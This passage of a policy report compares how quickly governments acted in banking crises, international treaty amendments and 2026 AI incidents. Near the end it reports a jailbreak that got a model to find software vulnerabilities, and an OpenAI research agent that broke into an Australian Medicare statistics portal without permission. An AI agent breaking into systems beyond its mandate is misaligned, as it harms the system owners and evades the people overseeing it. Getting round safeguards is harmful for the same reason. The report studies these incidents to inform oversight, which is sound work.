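Awalt describes a large conference of bankers, politicians and officials that agreed on little except the bank holiday. Ogden Mills, Hoover's Treasury secretary, who had stayed on to help, then took a few people into his office, and by 2:30 the next morning they had a definite plan. Awalt already had two draft laws locked away, one on reorganising closed banks and one letting banks raise money by selling preferred stock, a type of share. The first went into the new bill unchanged.

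Congress met at noon on 9 March. The House allowed 40 minutes of debate and no amendments on a bill that was not yet in print. The Republican leader, Bertrand Snell, said "the house is burning down" and told members to give the president what he asked for, according to the Congressional Record (1933). The Senate passed the bill 73 to 7, and Roosevelt signed it at 8:30 that evening, according to Financial History (2023).

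The Emergency Banking Act approved the bank holiday retroactively, gave the government control over which banks could reopen, and let the Federal Reserve issue extra currency backed by the banks' assets. Banks began to reopen on 13 March. Within two days, banks with 90% of the country's banking resources were operating again, and by the end of the month the public had returned two-thirds of the extra cash.

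### What the haste cost in 1933

Roosevelt told the country by radio that only sound banks would reopen. He had read the speech to his advisers the day before, but cut Awalt off when he started to warn that some unsound banks might reopen in the hurry. Nobody could examine thousands of banks properly in a week. The head of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco refused until 2 a.m. one night to support reopening Bank of America, which had over $600 million in deposits.

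Silber argues that an unofficial guarantee did more to restore confidence than the examinations did. The Federal Reserve was ready to supply reopened banks with as much cash as they needed, and Roosevelt privately promised to ask Congress to cover any losses. The government therefore took on a potentially huge obligation that Congress had not explicitly approved.

Many members of Congress never had a chance to read the bill, according to Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. The bill left out roughly 10,000 state banks outside the Federal Reserve System, so they couldn't borrow the new currency. On 20 March the House passed a correction after allowing an hour and a half of debate, more than twice the time it had given the original. Henry Steagall, chairman of the House banking committee, admitted to "unusual haste" (Congressional Record, 20 March 1933).

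Another provision extended the 1917 law from wartime to any national emergency the president declared. Presidents went on to use this power for other purposes until 1977, when Congress limited it to wartime again.

### The rescue law of 2008

In the spring of 2008, after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, two Treasury officials wrote a plan for a wider banking crisis. Swagel, one of the two, describes it in *The Financial Crisis* (2009). The government could buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages. The officials envisaged a $500 billion fund. The Treasury shared the plan with the Federal Reserve but did not take it to Congress, because it saw no chance of approval until a collapse was imminent.

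The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Between 5 and 19 September, investors withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds, which many people treated like bank accounts. This was more than 7% of the funds' assets, and companies that borrowed from the funds began to worry about paying their staff.

Where officials already had legal authority in 2008, they acted within days. The Federal Reserve used a 1932 law to lend to the insurer AIG the day after Lehman failed. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, using a fund that Congress had created in the 1930s to stabilise the dollar. In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Philip Wallach, who wrote a book about the legality of the response, calls this style of government "adhocracy" because officials never settled on clear principles.

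The larger rescue needed a new law. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The House rejected the resulting bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and share prices plunged. Congress then added unrelated tax breaks to the bill and passed it on 3 October, 13 days after the request.

The Treasury changed its plan almost at once. Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* (2008) warned on 9 October that buying assets would not be enough and that banks urgently needed more capital. Five days later, the Treasury announced that it would buy stakes in banks instead. The law was worded broadly enough to allow the switch without another vote.

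But Congress had voted for one programme and got another. Swagel says the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, had sincerely meant to buy assets, and that Congress would never have approved a proposal to buy parts of the banking system. He admits that the Treasury explained the change badly and that this increased hostility to the whole rescue. Ordinary banks had already complained that the guarantee for money market funds favoured their competitors.

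### One weekend in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology companies and their investors. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the federal insurance limit of $250,000 per customer. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise new capital. The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. By Friday morning, they had asked to withdraw another $100 billion.

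In the ten days before Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, its customers withdrew about $17 billion. Silicon Valley Bank lost deposits about 25 times as fast. Its customers could make transfers from their phones, and many knew one another and received the same warnings from investors.

California's banking regulator closed the bank on Friday morning. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and handles failed banks, took control. On Sunday evening, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that the bank's depositors would have access to all their money on Monday, including the uninsured part. They gave the same protection to depositors at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day.

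The guarantee came about three days after the run started. If the bank had stayed open and met Friday's requests, it would have paid out about 85% of its deposits by then. Closing the bank ended that run and gave regulators a weekend to decide how to protect other banks.

They could offer the guarantee because the law contains what Liang and Metrick (2018), in *The 2007-2009 Financial Crisis*, call a systemic risk exemption. The FDIC must normally handle a failed bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least. It can depart from that rule if two-thirds of its own board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it, and the Treasury secretary agrees after consulting the president. About a dozen officials therefore made the decision, and Congress didn't have to vote.

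Protecting uninsured depositors at the two banks cost the insurance fund more than $16 billion, which the FDIC recovered through a special charge on other banks. The beneficiaries included large companies that had ignored the insurance limit. Customers of other banks may now expect the same treatment and choose their banks less carefully. Even after the guarantee, a third large bank, First Republic, failed on 1 May.

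### Where the speed came from

| | 1933 | 2008 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity stopped first | All banking | Only bets against financial companies' shares | Business at the failed bank |
| Text or plan prepared | Order closing the banks and parts of the law | List of options, but no bill | Existing legal procedure |
| Delegated power | Doubtful until Congress confirmed it | Emergency loans and a guarantee | Full guarantee of deposits |
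| People deciding | A small drafting group, then Congress | Treasury and Federal Reserve, then Congress | About a dozen officials |
| Visible danger | Closures or limits on withdrawals in every state | Lehman's failure and frozen lending | A run that could spread to other banks |

Preparation helped only once somebody had the authority and the will to act. Hoover's draft order was useless on 3 March 1933, but Roosevelt used much the same text three days later. In 2008, the Treasury's options went unused for about six months, until a visible crisis made Congress willing to vote. In 2023, regulators already had the powers for both the closure and the guarantee, so they did not need a bill or public agreement about the danger.

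Stopping financial activity was most useful when the government still had to write the law. Roosevelt's 1933 bank holiday resembled a lockdown because it stopped withdrawals completely and needed no further adjustment. It also made life hard for people who needed cash. Stores extended credit, and 28 people in a Bronx traffic court served a day in jail rather than spend their cash on fines of $2 to $5. A longer holiday would have done much more damage, so the pause was valuable only because officials used it to prepare to reopen the banks.

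Weekends gave regulators a shorter pause without extra disruption, because banks and markets were already closed. Regulators would not have those two days with factories that run around the clock.

### Resolution plans

After 2008, Congress required the largest banking groups to plan for their own failure. These resolution plans, often called living wills, describe the services customers depend on, the staff, contracts and computer systems needed to run them, and the parts of the business that could be sold. Regulators check the plans and can demand changes. Much of the time needed for decisions is therefore spent before an emergency. If a bank fails, regulators should already know how to keep essential services running while shareholders and creditors take losses.

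Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was too small for this requirement under rules relaxed in 2019. A separate FDIC rule covered the bank itself, which filed its first plan in December 2022, three months before it failed. The plan had no visible effect on the weekend's main decision, which was to guarantee every deposit. On Friday the FDIC set up a temporary bank to pay insured depositors, but on Monday it had to replace it with one that served all depositors. It found a buyer two weeks later.

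Swiss officials set aside even a detailed resolution plan when Credit Suisse, a much larger bank, nearly failed the following week. The government feared that using the plan would spread the panic, so it issued emergency decrees to speed the bank's sale to its rival UBS. Plans can still help by giving officials information and an alternative if no buyer appears. But in both cases, officials preferred a solution that imposed fewer losses on depositors or other banks.

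### Does Congress decide anything in a crisis?

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule compare the rescue of 2008 with the response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001. They argue that in such emergencies legislators have no real alternative to giving the executive sweeping powers. The public demands quick action, nobody is sure what is happening, and legislators know they understand less than the officials asking for help. So they "hand the reins to the executive and hope for the best". Posner and Vermeule contrast this with the traditional view, associated with James Madison, that Congress must debate and authorise anything a president does beyond temporary measures.

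The House debate of 1933 fits Posner and Vermeule's argument almost perfectly. The 2008 case fits less well, since the House rejected the bill and Congress added oversight before passing it. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge such resistance but point out that the Treasury still got most of what it wanted.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq disagrees. His review of their later book, *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, opens with a White House meeting on 25 September 2008, a few days before the House vote. The administration sought support from congressional leaders, but the meeting broke up without a deal. Afterwards Paulson went down on one knee and begged House Speaker Nancy Pelosi not to abandon the bill. A president who could act first and wait for Congress to approve would not have needed her votes. Huq argues that law and legislatures still constrain presidents, partly by shaping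 the politics that Posner and Vermeule consider the real constraint.

Swagel's account supports each side on a different point. The Treasury had a plan in the spring of 2008 but did not carry it out because it lacked the legal power, so the need for a vote affected when the executive could act. But once Congress had passed the law, it had little control over how the Treasury spent the money.

### The months before each emergency

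All three responses look much slower when measured from when officials first had good evidence of the weakness. In March 1932, Hoover received a proposal to strengthen banks with preferred stock, which became law a year later. In 2007 the Treasury knew about rising foreclosures, and lending markets seized up that August. Even in the summer of 2008, examiners who had overseen Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for years struggled to accept that the two mortgage companies were insolvent.

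In 2023 the delay was mostly in supervision. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own record and found that its supervisors had underestimated how fragile Silicon Valley Bank was becoming as it grew. When they found problems, they did too little to make the bank fix them. In November 2021 they told the bank to correct six weaknesses in how it planned for a shortage of cash. When the bank failed 16 months later, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

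| Stage | Duration | Growth with yearly doubling | Growth with doubling every six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933, preferred-stock proposal to law | 12 months | 2-fold | About 400-fold |
| 1933, bank holiday to law | 4 days | 1.01-fold | 1.07-fold |
| 2008, lending markets seize up to law | 14 months | 2.2-fold | About 1,000-fold |
| 2008, Treasury request to law | 13 days | 1.02-fold | 1.2-fold |
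| 2023, warnings about cash to closure | 16 months | 2.5-fold | About 3,000-fold |
| 2023, start of run to guarantee | 3 days | 1.01-fold | 1.05-fold |

The emergency stages would be fast enough even if the economy doubled every six weeks, but the earlier stages would be too slow. A slowly developing harm might never cause the kind of panic that ended those earlier stages.

Silicon Valley Bank also grew faster than ordinary supervision could adjust. Its assets rose from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, doubling about every 15 months. In 2021 the bank moved into a group of larger banks that faced stricter supervision. Its new supervisory team did not issue a first full set of ratings until August 2022, when the bank had stopped growing and customers were already withdrawing money.

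## Ship safety and ozone treaties that change without new ratification

Regulators can close a bank in their own country in a weekend, but an international rule usually takes much longer because each government has to agree to it. If an automated economy's factories can move to whichever country has the weakest rules, some oversight of them will have to be international. Treaties on shipping and the ozone layer have cut years from the time it takes to change international rules by letting some changes take effect without waiting for every government to ratify them.

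### Amendments that never took effect

The main treaty on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Governments drew up the first version in 1914, after the Titanic sank. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect.

Each amendment needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the countries in the treaty. Their delegates had already agreed on the text, but each government then had to take it through its own approval procedure and formally notify IMO. According to IMO's *Conventions*, amending a treaty this way normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force. If a treaty took effect once 15 countries had accepted it, and 90 later joined, an amendment needed 60. A government that had no objection but never replied held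 up the amendment as much as one that refused.

IMO got around the problem by writing a new convention in 1974 that included all the stalled amendments. Cowley's *The International Maritime Organisation and national administrations* dates its entry into force to May 1980, so changes from 1966 took 14 years to become binding. A 1971 amendment to an older oil pollution treaty was meant to limit the size of tankers' cargo tanks, but the legal database i-law still lists it as not in force (i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution*).

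### What silence means

Under the 1974 convention, silence counts as consent to amendments of most technical rules, a method known as tacit acceptance. After IMO adopts an amendment, governments have two years to object, unless IMO's safety committee sets a shorter period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' ships make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect on a date shipowners have known since its adoption.

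IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. The first ones took longer: by Cowley's dates, a set adopted in 1981 took 34 months, and one adopted in 1983, which completely rewrote the rules on life-saving equipment, took 37. Tacit acceptance allows governments to set an early date but doesn't require them to.

Two conferences in November 1988 allow a fairly clean comparison of tacit and explicit acceptance. One adopted rules for a new distress radio system for ships, which took effect through tacit acceptance in February 1992. The other adopted a protocol to coordinate the timing of ship inspections, which needed explicit acceptance. Cowley listed February 1992 for both, but i-law records that the protocol took effect in February 2000. Inspection schedules are hardly controversial, so national procedures probably account for most of the extra eight years.

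IMO's own founding treaty still uses the old method, under which two-thirds of members must accept an amendment before it takes effect. A November 1991 amendment that gave an IMO committee a formal place in the treaty took effect in December 2008 (i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*).

### From a capsized ferry to a binding rule

On 6 March 1987 the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and had no warning light to show that they were open. Some of the company's captains had asked for such lights in 1985, and after the disaster the company fitted them to other ships within days.

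Britain raised the accident at IMO within two months. The resulting amendment required lights on the bridge showing whether the doors were closed and secured, and equipment such as television cameras to detect leaks. The United Nations' *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974* (1990) gives the later dates.

| Date | Stage | Months since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 1987 | The ferry capsizes | 0 |
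| 21 April 1988 | IMO's safety committee adopts the amendment | 13.5 |
| 21 April 1989 | The period for objections ends, with none received | 25.5 |
| 22 October 1989 | The amendment takes effect | 31.5 |
| 22 October 1992 | Older ships must also have leak detection | 67.5 |

More than half of the 31.5 months passed after governments had agreed on the text, even though nobody objected to it. If the number of ferries had doubled every year, there would have been six times as many by the time the rule took effect.

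The disaster also exposed careless management on shore. In response, IMO made a safety management code compulsory for shipping companies. Governments did not adopt the amendment requiring the code until 1994, seven years after the disaster, and it first took effect in July 1998. Tacit acceptance could not shorten those seven years, because it applies only after an amendment is adopted.

### Stronger cuts without ratification

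In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In May 1985 British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, on 16 September 1987.

They had a head start because they had already signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985. The treaty came 13 years after the chemists' warning. Its full effect will take much longer because CFCs stay in the air for decades. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would return to its 1980 state around 2066.

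The protocol originally required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Neither change needed ratification, because the protocol lets the parties adjust the cuts for chemicals it already covers.

A country has to submit a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus and can vote only as a last resort, in which case two-thirds must agree (*Montreal Protocol*). The decision binds every party, normally six months after the UN sends formal notice (*Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*). Even a country that voted against it has to comply or leave the treaty.

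The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all of them eight months later, on 5 August 1996 (United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996)). Counting the notice period before the meeting, the process took at least 14 months, which is just within the 17-month limit for correcting a harm that doubles every year. But the parties normally meet once a year, so a problem that appears just after the deadline for proposals would wait almost another year unless they called a special meeting.

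Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At a meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect for every party in September 1993, while the amendment took effect in June 1994.

The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment took effect in January 2019 for the first countries to ratify it. China joined in June 2021, India that September and the United States in October 2022, six years after the amendment was adopted. The United States had already begun cutting HFCs under a domestic law in January 2022, before it ratified the amendment.

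Once a country has ratified the Kigali Amendment, the parties can tighten its HFC cuts through the faster procedure. The text published by the Government of Canada also lets them adjust the figures for how strongly each gas warms the climate. Ratification therefore delays controls on each group of chemicals only once.

| Change | How it became binding | Adoption to effect | Growth with yearly doubling |
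|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments of 1995 | Decision binds all parties | 8 months | 1.6-fold |
| SOLAS ferry doors | Tacit acceptance | 18 months | 2.8-fold |
| SOLAS distress radio | Tacit acceptance | 39 months | 9.5-fold |
| Kigali Amendment, United States | Ratification | 6 years | 64-fold |
| SOLAS inspection protocol | Explicit acceptance | 11 years 3 months | About 2,400-fold |
| IMO founding treaty, 1991 amendment | Explicit acceptance | 17 years 1 month | About 140,000-fold |

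### Shipping's climate rules

Both methods work within limits that governments accepted when they joined the treaties. IMO's proposal to price ships' greenhouse gas emissions, called the Net-Zero Framework, strains those limits. It would make ships that exceed emissions limits pay into a fund. IMO drafted it as a change to an annex of MARPOL, its treaty on pollution from ships, which also uses tacit acceptance.

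In April 2025, 63 countries voted for the draft and 16 against, with 24 abstaining. Under tacit acceptance, about 36 of the annex's 108 parties would have had to object to block it, or fewer if they had enough ships. Explicit acceptance would have required 72 parties to accept it, more than the 63 that voted for it.

When countries met in October 2025 to adopt the framework, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed switching to explicit acceptance, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. A drafting group wrote out both options (LISCR's *MEPC ES 2 Meeting Summary*). A vote on the procedure was near when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, according to BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025). The meeting adjourned for a year without deciding.

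BIMCO, a shipowners' association, wants to keep tacit acceptance, which has been the norm for about 50 years. The draft framework set fixed dates starting just after the minimum 16-month wait. Under explicit acceptance, some of those dates could have passed before the rules took effect, if they ever did. But BIMCO concedes that the framework is not a minor adjustment and goes beyond what the treaty normally contains.

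The opponents' argument has some force. A government that agreed that its silence would count as consent to new engine standards may not have expected the same procedure to create a large international fund. IMO's lawyers advised that the annex could include such a fund if the parties wanted one, but in November 2026 several delegations still argued that compulsory payments fell outside the annex (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026)).

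World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the countries postponed adoption for a second time. They will continue from a weaker compromise text, and the measures can now take effect in 2029 at the earliest instead of 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). By then, countries were also fighting over the procedure that was supposed to save time.

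### Opting out and carrying out

Under SOLAS, a government that objects to an amendment doesn't have to follow it, even if the amendment takes effect for everyone else. This makes tacit acceptance easier to agree to, but it could leave a gap where a rule matters most. The Montreal Protocol doesn't let governments opt out of adjustments. That may have worked because few companies made CFCs and substitutes soon became available. A shared fund also pays for much of the change in developing countries.

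Countries also have to apply international rules at home. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out schedule when the Montreal Protocol's parties tighten theirs. Without such delegated power, a country could accept an obligation within months but take years to carry it out.

IMO has no power to enforce its conventions and relies on governments to inspect ships. Cowley, who had been the British government's Surveyor General, wrote that no government had enough surveyors to do all the required inspections, so governments delegated many inspections to private bodies. Countries that delegated everything generally had more accidents than average unless they took special measures. If the number of ships doubled every year, changing the rules faster would not reduce the shortage of inspectors.

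Frequent changes can also burden shipbuilders and crews, so IMO now normally brings SOLAS amendments into force only once every four years. The next date is 1 January 2028, and amendments that miss the cut-off usually wait until 2032. IMO can make exceptions for urgent matters, but the normal schedule is slower than tacit acceptance allows.

### A draft treaty on AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban AI training above a set amount of computing. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Because algorithms keep improving, the treaty needs a quick way to lower the limit.

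The head of the treaty's technical body could change the limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council approved it, and the United States and China, its first two members, would each have a veto. Either government alone could therefore restore the old limit after a month. This procedure is the reverse of tacit acceptance, because a new limit would end if the council did nothing.

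Scher and colleagues also suggest borrowing the Chemical Weapons Convention's lighter procedure for technical changes, which does treat silence as consent. A change recommended by the convention's executive council is approved unless a member objects within 90 days, and it takes effect 180 days after members are notified of the approval. Together, the two periods last about nine months, half the time the ferry amendment took to take effect after its adoption. But a single objection sends the proposal to the next full conference of members, whereas blocking a SOLAS amendment requires objections from more than a third of governments or from governments with half the world's tonnage.

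## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the reporting of AI incidents

In June 2026 the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models three days after their launch. This was the fastest known government action against a released AI model. The same month, an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and the Australian government did not find out until September.

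### Three days from launch to shutdown

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share an underlying system that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities.

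The times below are US Eastern Time. They come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about the jailbreak |
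| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's written order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable returns |

The two sides describe that Friday differently. The source at Anthropic told Axios that the 1 p.m. call gave no details of the threat. Officials said they had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

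The order barred only foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company shut out everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

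A shutdown this fast was possible because customers used the models through servers and had no copies. A company can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

### A letter instead of a rule

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that a normal regulation needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale.

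Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal powers cited in the letter. The first covers exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. The second, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power before (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

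Like the officials who guaranteed bank deposits in 2023, the department could act quickly because Congress had delegated power to it in advance. But it was unclear whether that power covered this case. Someone who uses an AI model online sends text to a server and gets text back, without receiving the model. Harvard Law Review notes that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers.

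In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover remote access. Anthropic complied with the order within five hours, long before a court could have decided whether it did. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to sign off on "is informed" letters.

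Four House members, two from each party, had already asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the 2018 law's interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Skipping the review saved time but removed a chance for other departments to question the evidence.

### Was the order justified?

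Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)).

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could do the same, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that no company could release new models if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out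 in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Many security experts sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

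David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, defended the order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his account that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Another official told Axios that other companies' models were less capable than Mythos and so did not pose the same threat.

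That last argument partly answers Anthropic's main objection. A flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model behind them is more dangerous, even if the first thing it lets through is harmless. Anthropic's tests found that this jailbreak did not expose any of Mythos' special abilities. But the testing took time, and on Friday evening officials had to decide whether to leave the model running until it was done. They could have given Anthropic a few days to investigate, or asked for a narrower restriction.

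An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government made the motives for the order harder to judge. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government did not publish the order or its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not tell how much the order reflected the risk and how much the dispute.

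### Eighteen days to reverse the order

The House members asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. In practice, the company and the government negotiated the terms. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

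Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Anthropic did not describe these promises as conditions. But when Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he cited "significant progress" and the company's commitment to work on standards for security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

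The government issued the order about a day after Amazon's call but took 18 days to reverse it. Much of the testing and argument that would normally come before a decision happened afterwards, when a model released to hundreds of millions of people was already offline. An economy that doubled every year would grow by only 3% in 18 days, so by that measure waiting for better evidence would have mattered little. But a really dangerous jailbreak could do serious harm in a few hours.

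The order against Anthropic's models may also have moved the United States closer to prior approval. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that this amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

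But the government had already helped test Fable before its launch, and people close to Anthropic said officials had approved the release or at least had not objected. Testing in advance did not prevent the dispute. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and milder remedies to use when it finds one.

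### Twelve weeks to report a break-in

The US government learned of the jailbreak two days after the launch because Amazon called, and the Australian government had to wait for OpenAI to discover what an OpenAI agent had done.

On 19 June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

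| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

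OpenAI found the breach while reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It sent the email about four weeks later, to an address for tips from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours after that, during a daily check. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026). The figures support his complaint, but the government also took nine days to pass the news from one of its mailboxes to his office.

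The agent had finished within about an hour, so a faster warning could not have stopped it. But it had found a way to make the server follow instructions without a password. Until someone told Services Australia, other agents or human hackers could have used the same weakness.

### What a reporting deadline can shorten

Two American states have set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident.

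If one of these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the warning would have arrived after 69 days under California's rule or 57 under New York's, instead of 83. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before discovery. A shorter deadline could also give a company a reason to search its old records less thoroughly, unless the law also required it to monitor its agents.

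The state laws would probably not have helped Australia anyway. They require reports to state authorities, which would have had to pass the warning on to Australia. California also largely limits the duty to incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and a break-in at a statistics portal might not qualify.

The table compares these delays at the two fastest speeds from the growth models.

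| Process | Duration | Growth with yearly doubling | Growth with doubling every six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's call to the Fable shutdown | About 1 day | 1.002-fold | 1.02-fold |
| New York's reporting deadline | 72 hours | 1.006-fold | 1.05-fold |
| California's reporting deadline | 15 days | 1.03-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Fable order to its withdrawal | 18 days | 1.03-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | 1.1-fold | 2.4-fold |
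| Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 83 days | 1.2-fold | 3.9-fold |

All of these would be short enough for an economy that doubled every year. But the use of AI agents could grow much faster than the economy. If it doubled every eleven weeks, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for AI research effort, twice as many agents would be at work by the time OpenAI sent its email.

### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

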